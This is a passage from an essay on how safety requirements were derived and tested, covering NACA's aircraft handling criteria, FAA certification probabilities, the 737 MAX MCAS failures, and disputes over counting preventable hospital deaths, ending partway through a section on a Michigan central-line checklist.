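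The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the two sides in the early dispute over aircraft handling chauffeurs and airmen. The chauffeurs, mostly Europeans, wanted a winged car that only needed steering. The airmen put control first. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was so unstable that hardly anyone but the Wrights could have flown it, according to Abzug and Larrabee's *Airplane Stability and Control* (2002).

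Wind tunnel tests could show how stable a design was, but not how stable it should be. Two British researchers reported a general view that an aircraft should be "stable, but not too stable". That was too vague to guide the design of a tail, just as Guide 51's "tolerable" is too vague to guide the design of a ladder. Many skilled pilots disliked even that much stability. In 1916 Jerome Hunsaker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who recommended stability, conceded that their prejudice "appears to have a rational foundation". French pilots had complained that stable aircraft moved too violently in gusty air. Thousands of Americans learned to fly in an unstable aircraft, the Curtiss Jenny.

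NACA's staff began measuring how aircraft handled in 1919. In *Preliminary Report on Free Flight Tests*, Warner and Norton described flying two Jennys to measure the forces a pilot had to apply to the controls to hold steady flight. In 1921, after two years of such tests, Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen wrote that a pilot generally "does not know a stable from an unstable machine", and is just as happy with the unstable one if the forces on the controls are small. This suggested that pilots judged an aircraft largely by what they felt in their hands, but nobody followed it up for years. Norton left in 1923. The Navy then sent NACA its pilots' impressions of about twenty aircraft, which included remarks about the "feel" of the controls but no numbers. NACA cancelled the project in 1927.

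By 1935 the dispute was over, and the designer Kelly Johnson could call the reasons for stability "more or less obvious". Pilots' work had changed since 1920. They now flew for longer and got tired, landed faster, flew through cloud on instruments, and had to take a hand off the controls to work the radio, so the pilots of 1920 had not necessarily been wrong. Engineers now agreed that an aircraft needed some stability but not too much, and that a fighter needed less than an airliner, but they still could not say how much either needed.

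### Warner's list and the Stinson

Edward Warner, who had flown the 1919 tests with Norton, had to be more definite. In late 1935 United Airlines hired him to help specify a four-engined airliner three times the size of the DC-3. This airliner became the prototype Douglas DC-4. Nobody knew how such a large aircraft would handle. Warner asked airline pilots, engineers at manufacturers and airlines, and researchers what handling they wanted and how to test for it, and turned their answers into requirements. He then asked NACA for help.

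Hartley Soulé (1940) described in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* how NACA's staff then reworked Warner's survey into a schedule that paired each requirement with a test. For example, at 120 miles per hour or more, the ailerons (hinged wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll) had to bank the aircraft by 15 degrees within two seconds. Soulé warned that most of the numbers were "quantitatively unreliable" because there was so little data on what pilots found satisfactory. He also expected that different kinds of aircraft would eventually need different numbers.

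In the autumn of 1937 NACA tried the schedule on a Stinson SR-8E, a five-seat, single-engined cabin aircraft. NACA wanted to test the schedule as much as the aircraft, to find out whether engineers could measure each item precisely enough and whether the items captured what pilots cared about. The engineers fitted hydraulic cylinders to the control wheel to record how hard the pilot pushed and pulled, and measured the force on the rudder pedal with a gauge made for car brakes. They also tried filming ordinary cockpit instruments, because other organizations did not have NACA's recorders. The filming worked badly, partly because the stopwatch's hand was too thin to show clearly on film.

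Measurements can easily miss what a pilot notices. In the Stinson, the cables between the control wheel and the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, stretched under load. Changing the tail setting therefore changed how far the pilot had to move the wheel at different speeds, though it hardly altered the elevator angles needed. With the tail set nose-heavy and the flaps up, the aircraft seemed unstable to its pilot, but engineers who looked only at the tail would have thought the pilot mistaken because the elevator was behaving much as before.

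### The slow oscillation that pilots ignored

A disturbed aircraft can begin a slow oscillation called the *phugoid*. If its nose drops, it speeds up, and the extra speed gives the wings more lift, so it climbs. Climbing slows it down until the lift falls and the nose drops again. Each cycle can last half a minute.

It seemed reasonable to require that this motion be slow and die away. The schedule required each cycle to last at least 40 seconds and the swings to shrink to a fifth of their original size within four cycles, so each swing could be only about two-thirds as large as the one before. To test this, the pilot trimmed the Stinson to fly steadily, pushed the wheel forward until the plane had gained 5 or 10 miles per hour, let go, and recorded the speed as it rose and fell.

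The Stinson failed. Its cycles were shorter than 40 seconds at every speed up to 140 miles per hour. Earlier flights of other aircraft had given a rule of thumb for the length of a cycle with the engine idling,

P = 0.262 V,

where P is in seconds and V is the speed in miles per hour. At 100 miles per hour a cycle therefore lasts about 26 seconds, and an ordinary aircraft would have to fly at about 153 to reach 40. Since the length of the cycle depends mostly on speed, and the designer has little control over it, Soulé called a fixed minimum illogical.

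The rule about shrinking swings failed because aircraft that did not meet it could still satisfy their pilots. At most speeds the Stinson's swings shrank too slowly, and in three of the four combinations of flap position and engine power they grew at some speeds. Soulé had already found similar results when he compared the phugoid with pilots' opinions of several aircraft in *Flight measurements of dynamic longitudinal stability of several airplanes* (1936). He concluded that the amount of damping, meaning how quickly the swings shrink, was "of no importance at the present time", although he still thought it desirable that they not grow at speeds where a pilot might let go of the wheel.

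Robert Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* went further and dropped the requirement. He finished the report in March 1941, and NACA issued it as Report 755 in 1943. Pilots probably didn't mind the phugoid because it is so slow that they correct it without noticing, as a driver corrects a slight drift across the lane. Gilruth did require a faster oscillation, in which the nose bobs up and down every few seconds, to disappear after one cycle, because gusts set it off and make the ride rough.

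Keeping the phugoid rule would have wasted some test flights, and it might also have made aircraft worse in ways that pilots did notice. Soulé doubted that designers could make an aircraft stable in this way under all conditions without making something else worse.

### Pounds of pull for each g

In level flight, an aircraft's wings carry its weight, a load of 1 g. In a tight turn or a sharp pull-up they carry several times as much, and they break if the load gets too high. An aircraft is dangerous if a light pull on the stick can produce that load, but if it takes both arms and a foot braced against the instrument panel, the pilot can't turn sharply when necessary.

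The schedule required that a pull of between 60 and 200 pounds bring the aircraft to 80 percent of its design load at any speed. The pull was below the 60-pound minimum in all the Stinson's tests. Soulé decided that the requirement needed revision and suggested letting the force vary with speed.

Gilruth had far more data to work with. By 1941 his team had fully tested sixteen aircraft, from light planes to a Boeing bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. In each, instruments recorded the positions of the controls, the forces on them and the aircraft's movements while an experienced test pilot flew a set programme, and the engineers then compared the records with the pilot's opinion. For turns, Gilruth settled on *stick force per g*, the extra pull needed for each extra g. If k is the stick force per g and n is the load on the wings in g, the pull in pounds is

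F = k(n − 1).

The 1 is there because an aircraft in level flight is already at 1 g, and the pilot has trimmed it to fly that way without pulling on the stick. In simple theory k hardly changes with speed. At twice the speed, the air pushes four times as hard on an elevator at a given angle, but the pilot needs only a quarter of the angle to produce the same g. One number can therefore describe an aircraft over much of its speed range, which the old requirement could not do.

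Gilruth set three limits. For transports and heavy bombers, k had to be below 50 pounds per g. For lighter types, it had to be below 6 pounds per g, because fighter pilots described anything higher as heavy. In any aircraft, the pilot had to pull with a steady force of at least 30 pounds to reach the structure's maximum allowed load, so that nobody would overload the aircraft by accident.

For a fighter with an allowable load of 9 g, the 30-pound rule requires k to be at least 30/(9 − 1) = 3.75, which Gilruth rounded to 4, so the designer has to aim for between about 4 and 6 pounds per g. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the load is 2 g and the pilot pulls 4 to 6 pounds. At the upper limit, reaching 9 g takes 6 × 8 = 48 pounds. For a transport with an allowable load of 4 g, k has to lie between 30/3 = 10 and 50, so the same turn takes 10 to 50 pounds. Forces that high would exhaust a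 fighter pilot, but an airliner seldom turns so steeply.

The formula also shows that the requirements can contradict each other. For a small aircraft with an allowable load of 5 g, the 30-pound rule requires k to be at least 7.5, but the limit for lighter types requires it to be below 6. Gilruth remarked that light aircraft would have higher values than fighters, so he presumably intended the 6-pound limit for fighters, but his wording doesn't restrict it to them.

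Tests of wartime fighters at Langley confirmed that pilots cared a great deal about stick force per g. They cared less about how the force changed with speed in straight flight, which mainly affected how tired they got on long flights.

The rule for rolling improved in a similar way. Gilruth replaced the fixed angle in a fixed time with the ratio pb/2V, where p is the rate of roll in radians per second, b the wingspan in feet and V the airspeed in feet per second. The ratio is roughly the angle of the corkscrew path that a wing tip traces through the air. Among some twenty aircraft, pilots had always judged those with a ratio below 0.07 unsatisfactory. To reach 0.07 at 200 miles per hour, a fighter with a 40-foot wingspan has to roll at about 59 degrees per second, but a bomber with a 120-foot wingspan only at about 20. Pilots were apparently already allowing for size, and the ratio made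 that allowance part of the rule.

### What made correction possible

This is a clear case of what Chang calls epistemic iteration. Engineers learned from pilots' opinions which measurements mattered, and designers then used those measurements to aim for good handling before any pilot had flown the aircraft. In *Analysis and Prediction of Longitudinal Stability of Airplanes*, Gilruth and White found among fifteen aircraft that pilots' sense of stability best matched the change in elevator angle needed for a given change in the wing's angle to the air. Designers could measure this elevator change in a wind tunnel.

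Neither pilots' opinions nor instrument measurements would have been enough alone. The Navy's reports in the 1920s recorded opinions but no measurements, and the numbers in the phugoid rule did not match any pilot's opinion. NACA also benefited from testing many different aircraft in the same way. In a separate project, Langley's engineers fitted a single Brewster bomber with one tail after another. Making and installing the parts took so long that the aircraft was soon obsolete, and the last report came out only in 1946. Gilruth, by contrast, could borrow finished aircraft from the Army and later, at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board, from private companies.

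Feedback was also quick. A pilot could say after one flight that the stick was too heavy, whereas a rule against a rare disaster might go untested for decades. Hardly anyone had a reason to defend a badly chosen numerical requirement. Pilots, manufacturers and the armed services all wanted aircraft that flew well, and no company's business yet depended on keeping a particular requirement, such as one for damping the phugoid.

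Gilruth also published the reasons for his requirements, which made them easier to challenge. He allowed full use of the ailerons to push an aircraft's nose up to 20 degrees out of line with its path. He admitted that this limit seemed surprisingly high, but too many satisfactory aircraft came close to it for him to ignore them. He wrote that the requirements as a whole went as far towards the ideal as existing design methods allowed, and he expected to revise them. The requirements therefore depended partly on what manufacturers could build in 1941.

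Gilruth's requirements rest largely on the judgment of experienced test pilots. The greatest weakness of this evidence is that neither he nor Soulé compared the accident records of aircraft that met the requirements with those of aircraft that did not. They therefore did not show that aircraft pilots like to fly crash less often, though this is plausible.

This matters most for spiral instability. Most aircraft, if left alone, slowly tip into a turn that tightens into a dive. Gilruth set no requirement against this because it had not made aircraft harder for pilots to fly, and because a cure would have conflicted with qualities he knew to be essential. An autopilot later proved a better answer. Pilots who can see the horizon correct the tilt without thinking, but a pilot in cloud who is not proficient with instruments cannot feel it, and so many have died this way that the manoeuvre is known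 as the graveyard spiral. However many test pilots had not minded the spiral, their opinions could not have shown that it was harmless to a beginner in cloud.

### When the aircraft changed

The armed services soon wrote their own specifications, which Abzug and Larrabee describe as following NACA's lead. This made the research agency's advice a condition of sale. Later versions divided aircraft into classes and flights into phases, as Soulé had half expected. The US Air Force published a companion volume to one version, MIL-F-8785B, with some of the data and arguments behind the requirements, so a designer who disagreed with a number could find out where it came from.

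In his list, Gilruth assumed that the pilot's hand was connected to the elevator and could feel the air pushing back. He considered controls that blocked this feeling undesirable. Fast jets later needed such controls because the forces were too great for a human arm, and engineers added devices that pushed back on the stick artificially. Designers could then choose the stick force per g almost freely, and a good value no longer guaranteed that the rest of the aircraft's response was good. If the nose responds late, for instance, a pilot may keep overcorrecting and set up an oscillation that would stop if they let go. Gilruth had limited the delay in rolling to a fifth of a second but set no such limit for raising the nose.

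Soulé and Gilruth had both limited their verdict on the phugoid to "the present time", and the question was later reopened. Some military engineers thought that their colleagues were neglecting the phugoid in aircraft that relied partly on mechanical devices for stability. Pilots who flew in all weathers agreed that they wanted any oscillation either to die out within a few cycles or to be too slow to notice. The Air Force paid Princeton University to study the question again.

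Requirements for aircraft that take off vertically were harder to write, because many of Gilruth's requirements apply at a stated airspeed and a hovering aircraft has none. *An Examination of Handling Qualities Criteria for V/STOL Aircraft* therefore started from the military requirements for helicopters and aeroplanes, then changed and added to them using flight experience, simulators and pilots' comments. Later, designers made fighters unstable so that they would respond faster, and relied on automatic controls to keep them steady. Such a fighter feels stable to its pilot, but without those controls it would fail the requirement that had seemed obvious in 1935.

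Engineers working on a new kind of aircraft therefore still have to ask a pilot how well it handles. In 1969 the test pilot George Cooper and the engineer Robert Harper published a scale for recording the pilot's answer. The pilot flies a defined task, such as an instrument landing, to a stated standard of accuracy, then answers up to three questions. Is the aircraft controllable? Can the pilot do the task adequately with a tolerable workload? Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 to 3 means the aircraft is satisfactory, 4 to 6 means its faults warrant improvement, 7 to 9 means they require it, and 10 means the pilot would lose control during part of the task.

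*Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, a 1984 lecture by Harper and Cooper, defended this reliance on opinion by arguing that engineers see only parts of the system, while the pilot experiences all of it at work. Pilots can disagree, and engineers can learn little about an aircraft's handling in aerial combat from a rating of 4 for landing. But if an aircraft meets every written limit and still gets a 7, the engineers have to find out what the limits left out.

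## Aircraft certification: how safe is safe enough

While NACA's engineers were still finding out what pilots wanted from an aircraft, the US government had to decide which aircraft could fly commercially. In the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Congress ordered the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft "as to their airworthiness". Congress defined the terms "aircraft", "airport", "airman" and "emergency landing field", but not "airworthiness".

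That left the job to the Secretary, who could demand full details of a design, its calculations and its materials. The Secretary could also accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer. The first detailed regulations came out that December. *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011) puts their length at 45 pages, compared with about 3,600 today. In practice an aircraft was airworthy if it met the written minimum requirements, which is an operational definition of the kind Bridgman described.

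A manufacturer showed that a design met the requirements by obtaining a *type certificate*, which covers every aircraft built to that design. The first went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane, on 29 March 1927, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. Its manufacturer had applied only eight weeks earlier. By January 1930 the government had issued 287 type certificates, according to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*.

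The lack of a definition does not seem to have troubled the industry. Its leaders had urged the government to pass the law because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without it, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation today. A certificate gave customers a reason to trust an aircraft, whatever each of them meant by safe. But meeting a minimum requirement doesn't show how much risk remains. One design that passed could crash ten times as often as another. Congress provided a way to find out by ordering the Secretary to investigate accidents and publish their causes, and by allowing aircraft to be re-rated.

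### A list against forgetting

The pilot's checklist is a much simpler procedure. On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. The Army pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

The Army's board of inquiry blamed the crash on locked controls. It gave three possible reasons in its findings, which the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force reproduces in *Model 299 Crash* (1935). The pilot might never have tried to release the lock, pressed the handle only partway, or pressed it fully without the lock releasing. The board thought that a pilot in this aircraft would probably not notice the locked controls until it was too late. In an account published by the Air Force Historical Foundation in *30 Oct 1935*, the co-pilot, Donald Putt, later recalled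 that neither he nor Hill had unlocked them.

The Army bought thirteen more of the bombers for testing, and twelve went to Langley Field. Schamel, in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About*, writes that the pilots there wrote four checklists, for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. They could write "unlock the controls" without first agreeing on what safety meant, because every pilot already wanted the controls unlocked and the list only made the step harder to forget.

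Later accounts have embellished the story. Chaisson (2026) writes in *Model 299* that the board recommended checklists, but the findings that the museum reproduces do not mention them. Historic Wings (2012) credits Boeing with the idea. Written checks were not new in 1935. In *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), Walter Boyne identified close precursors, including a British squadron's hints for the Bristol Fighter from March 1918, which told pilots what oil pressure and temperature to look for. Checklists became routine only after the crash.

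The success of the lists has been exaggerated too. Schamel reports that the twelve bombers flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Fortress Went Down* (2004), Phillip Meilinger gives 9,200 flying hours without a major accident. The two figures probably describe the same flying, since together they imply an average speed of about 196 miles per hour. Surgeons later borrowed the checklist, and *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* quotes a version of the story in which the 1.8 million miles were flown "through several conflicts without one accident". That cannot be true of the B-17 in general, because the Army lost thousands of them in the Second World War. Even the first of the test aircraft had a landing accident in December 1936, before it reached Langley, according to This Day in Aviation's *2 December 1936*.

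The documented record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the bombers would have had one major accident every 10,000 hours without any checklist. The chance of getting through 9,200 hours with none would still have been

e^(−9,200/10,000) ≈ 0.40,

or two in five. The crews also trained rigorously and planned with care, because they knew another crash could end the programme. The checklist very probably helped, since it guards against exactly the mistake that Putt described, but the mileage does not prove it.

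### Where one in a billion came from

As aircraft grew more complicated, regulators needed to know how unlikely a dangerous failure had to be. British regulators worked out a number in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and then used it in their general requirements. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on rule 25.1309, explains how the number was calculated.

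The regulators began with a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics or electronics, which gave a budget of one in ten million for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on Concorde to check it against that budget proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

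(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The accident rate is the input best supported by evidence. The one-tenth share of accidents attributed to aircraft systems is a rough estimate, the figure of one hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions is an assumption, and dividing the risk equally among them is a convenience. Regulators also had to decide how much risk was acceptable, which accident data could not determine. They started from the existing accident rate, but they could have demanded half of it, or tolerated twice as much for a supersonic aircraft. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA described its numerical criteria as based on historical data about accidents and incidents, which makes them seem more empirical than they are.

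The result depends heavily on the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. An aircraft with a thousand, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the budgeted risk while passing every individual check. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The rule requires each catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. But the risks from different failures add up. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total. A failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours would be expected 0.06 times in that period, which fits the FAA's explanation. A hundred different failures at the limit would together be expected to cause six catastrophes. A real design should do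 better, because many of its failures will be far rarer than the limit.

Engineers apply the number by first rating how bad each failure would be. The FAA pairs the three most serious ratings with these limits:

| Rating of the failure | What it would do | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
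| Hazardous | Overload the crew, or seriously injure or kill a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA's probability figures are guidance rather than law, and the FAA says they are not goals for the accident rate. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. With a few exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however low the fault's calculated probability. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA asks for particular design features instead, because it could not work out the probabilities.

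The number has been useful despite its shaky origins. An engineer can reject a design because of it, and a critic can see where each factor came from and dispute it. This is harder when a limit is stated only in words, as most limits in AI companies' safety frameworks are.

### What testing cannot show

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours of operation without the failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

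Engineers can partly avoid this by testing components. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. A manufacturer can test enough pumps to check the failure rate of a single pump. The multiplication only works if nothing makes both pumps fail together, such as a fire or a mechanic who installs both wrongly.

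Software makes independence much harder to defend, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley centre argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that having separate teams write different versions does not solve the problem. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

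Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and its testers knew almost nothing about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly

t/(t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is only about one half. Better prior knowledge, for instance from similar programs, would improve the odds, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to show that the probability of failure is near one in a billion.

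The FAA accepts much of this. It says that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and that manufacturers may instead use *development assurance*, a planned set of checks on how they write, review and verify the requirements and the design. The worse a failure would be, the stricter the checks have to be. This is sensible, but it replaces evidence about how often software fails with evidence about how carefully people made it, and nobody knows how to convert that care into failures per hour.

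The obvious reply is that airliners rarely crash. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. Even if the average flight lasted only two hours, that would be one fatal accident in nearly 12 million hours, far better than the one in a million hours from which the Concorde calculation began. The FAA similarly defends keeping the old numbers on the grounds that the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable".

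The sociologist John Downer accepts the record but explains it differently. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that tests and calculations could never have established such reliability in advance. Manufacturers achieved it, he says, by changing their designs slowly and learning from decades of crashes, so that each new airliner incorporates most of the lessons from earlier ones. This seems right, and it means that the accident record is evidence for the combination of rules, training, maintenance and investigation that produced it, but cannot confirm that any particular failure has a probability of one in a billion. The record is also least useful for a part that no airliner has had before.

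### The pilots in the calculation

The Boeing 737 MAX had such a part. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled near a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing did this partly to satisfy rules on how the controls feel, which developed from the flying-qualities requirements of the 1940s.

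Faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The rules allow a major failure to happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and allow a single fault to cause it, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counter it with the controls, and that if it continued they would switch off the motor moving the tail.

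The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (September 2019). Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this movement. In the real flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these alerts, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The assumption did have some basis, because the day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely.

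The safety assessment of MCAS depended heavily on the assumption that crews would recover from a false activation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a false sensor reading triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew recovers, the failure meets the limit for a major failure. If one crew in ten does not, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. No plausible improvement in the sensor would have mattered as much as whether all crews recovered or only nine in ten.

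The FAA was poorly placed to question the rating. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (October 2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents as the software changed. Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, under a system that developed from an arrangement Congress had allowed in 1926. The panel found signs that some of these employees had been under undue pressure.

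Boeing and the FAA were slow to correct the design even after the first crash. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about fifteen fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event.

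The safety board had recommended better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and in 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly they expected pilots to respond to failures. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that they will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what happens if the crew makes a mistake. But the FAA still does not think it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning seems recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may still count the pilots' response as successful.

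## Hospital checklists and the counting of medical errors

Doctors borrowed the checklist from pilots, but they were less sure what they wanted it to prevent. A plane crash is easy to recognize. When a very sick patient dies after a mistake, doctors may disagree about whether the mistake killed the patient, whether anyone could have avoided it, and whether the patient would have died that week anyway.

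### Counting preventable deaths

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals. It got these figures by scaling up two studies, one in New York and one in Utah and Colorado, in which doctors had read patients' records. A review published the next year, *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, found good support for the claim that medical care injures about 3 to 4 percent of hospital patients, but much weaker support for the number of preventable deaths. The original studies had not defined a preventable injury, and nobody had formally checked whether the doctors' judgments about preventability were reliable.

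In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 specialists in internal medicine review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, for a total of 383 reviews, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). The reviewers thought better care might have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and probably or definitely would have prevented 6 percent. These figures were close to those of earlier studies. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the other reviewers disagreed, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. Hayward and Hofer estimated that with the best care, only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived for at least three more months in good health.

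An overall figure can look solid even when reviewers agree on hardly any individual death. Suppose that three reviewers each call 6 percent of deaths preventable but choose them at random. All three report the same total, yet the chance that at least two of them pick a given death is only

3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. Real reviewers do better than this, but the example shows why similar totals from two studies don't prove that either has found the preventable deaths.

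Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine's report, attacked the new study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He wrote that the patients were mostly elderly veterans, that only 62 of them had more than one review, and that the 0.5 percent figure came from seven patients. But his main objection was ethical. He thought it indefensible to say that an error doesn't "count" because the patient was going to die soon. More record reviews could answer his complaints about the sample but not his ethical objection.

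Leape is right that a hospital should fix the cause of an error whether the patient had three days left or thirty years. But anyone who wants to rank medical error against cancer as a cause of death has to know how much longer the patients would have lived without the error. The two purposes require different counts, and people confused them in the public debate. Hayward was less dismissive of the problem than the headlines suggested. *Patient Safety Alert* quotes him as saying that the study "generally supports the notion that there is a big problem".

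The estimates did not converge. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated that medical error caused 251,454 deaths a year in the United States, which would have made it the country's third-leading cause of death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, replied that this figure was simply the average of four earlier estimates. One of the four, from a company that sells hospital ratings, implied that more than half of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable. The other three each extrapolated from 14 deaths or fewer, and none of the four had a stated method for deciding whether an injury had caused a death. For instance, a patient with failing organs might get a rash from an antibiotic that the hospital knew to avoid. The rash is a preventable injury, but if the patient dies of organ failure a week later, it probably did not contribute to the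 death.

According to Shojania and Dixon-Woods, studies designed to judge preventability usually find that fewer than 5 percent of hospital deaths were preventable. The largest such study found 3.6 percent, which would mean about 25,000 deaths a year, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure. But *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates from 6 to 27 percent. The estimates may vary because preventability is hard to judge. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a test of repeated reviews, reviewers agreed well on whether medical care had injured a patient who later died, but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented the injury.

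The British government planned to rank English hospitals by their avoidable deaths, using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, called the method unsuitable, partly because it is hard to tell whether any one death was avoidable. Each hospital would also have had very few deaths reviewed, about 13 a year if 150 hospitals had shared the reviews equally. If 3.6 percent of deaths were avoidable, reviewers could expect to find about one per hospital every two years, so one doubtful judgement could have moved a hospital from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

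### Fewer failures or better coping

All these counts treat safety as a lack of bad outcomes. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) calls this idea *Safety-I*, "a state where as few things as possible go wrong", and argues that it misdirects attention. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and learn nothing from the 9,999 successes. A perfectly safe hospital would also have nothing to measure, so its managers would find it hard to show that their safety work had achieved anything.

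Hollnagel and colleagues propose adding *Safety-II*, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, to the existing Safety-I approach. Hospital staff constantly adjust their work, because patients have several illnesses at once and an emergency department can't close when it is short of nurses. A guideline on headaches may run to fifty pages, and a doctor who followed all of it for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore distinguish *work-as-imagined* (what should happen under normal conditions) from *work-as-done* (what staff actually do). Someone who thinks in terms of Safety-I will tend to see a departure from the procedure as a fault, although on the Safety-II view it may have kept the patient alive.

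Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, objects to the contrast itself. She argues in *Safety III* (2020) that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Aircraft certification supports her objection, because the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe exists so that an aircraft can cope with a failure and keep flying. Hollnagel's criticism of Safety-I fits hospitals better, since he and his colleagues say that hospitals adopted older industrial ideas rather uncritically. Even there, the 2018 commentary *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* warns against dismissing Safety-I just because people have not always carried it out faithfully.

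Safety-II is also difficult to turn into a procedure. An inspector can count infections much more easily than the occasions when a nurse noticed a problem and quietly worked around it. Someone also has to decide what "going right" means. A team that keeps a dying patient alive in intensive care for two more weeks may have coped very well, while the family believes those weeks were a mistake.

Hollnagel and colleagues want hospitals to use both approaches. They mention the surgical checklist among several World Health Organization (WHO) projects that seem plausible separately but could have unintended effects on other work. But both sides in this dispute agree that patients should not catch blood infections from hospital equipment, and some of the best evidence for checklists concerns those infections.

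### Five steps in Michigan

A *central line* is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood. In a project that Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006, intensive care units in Michigan used a five-step checklist to prevent this. Staff had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, choose the vein under the collarbone where possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needed.

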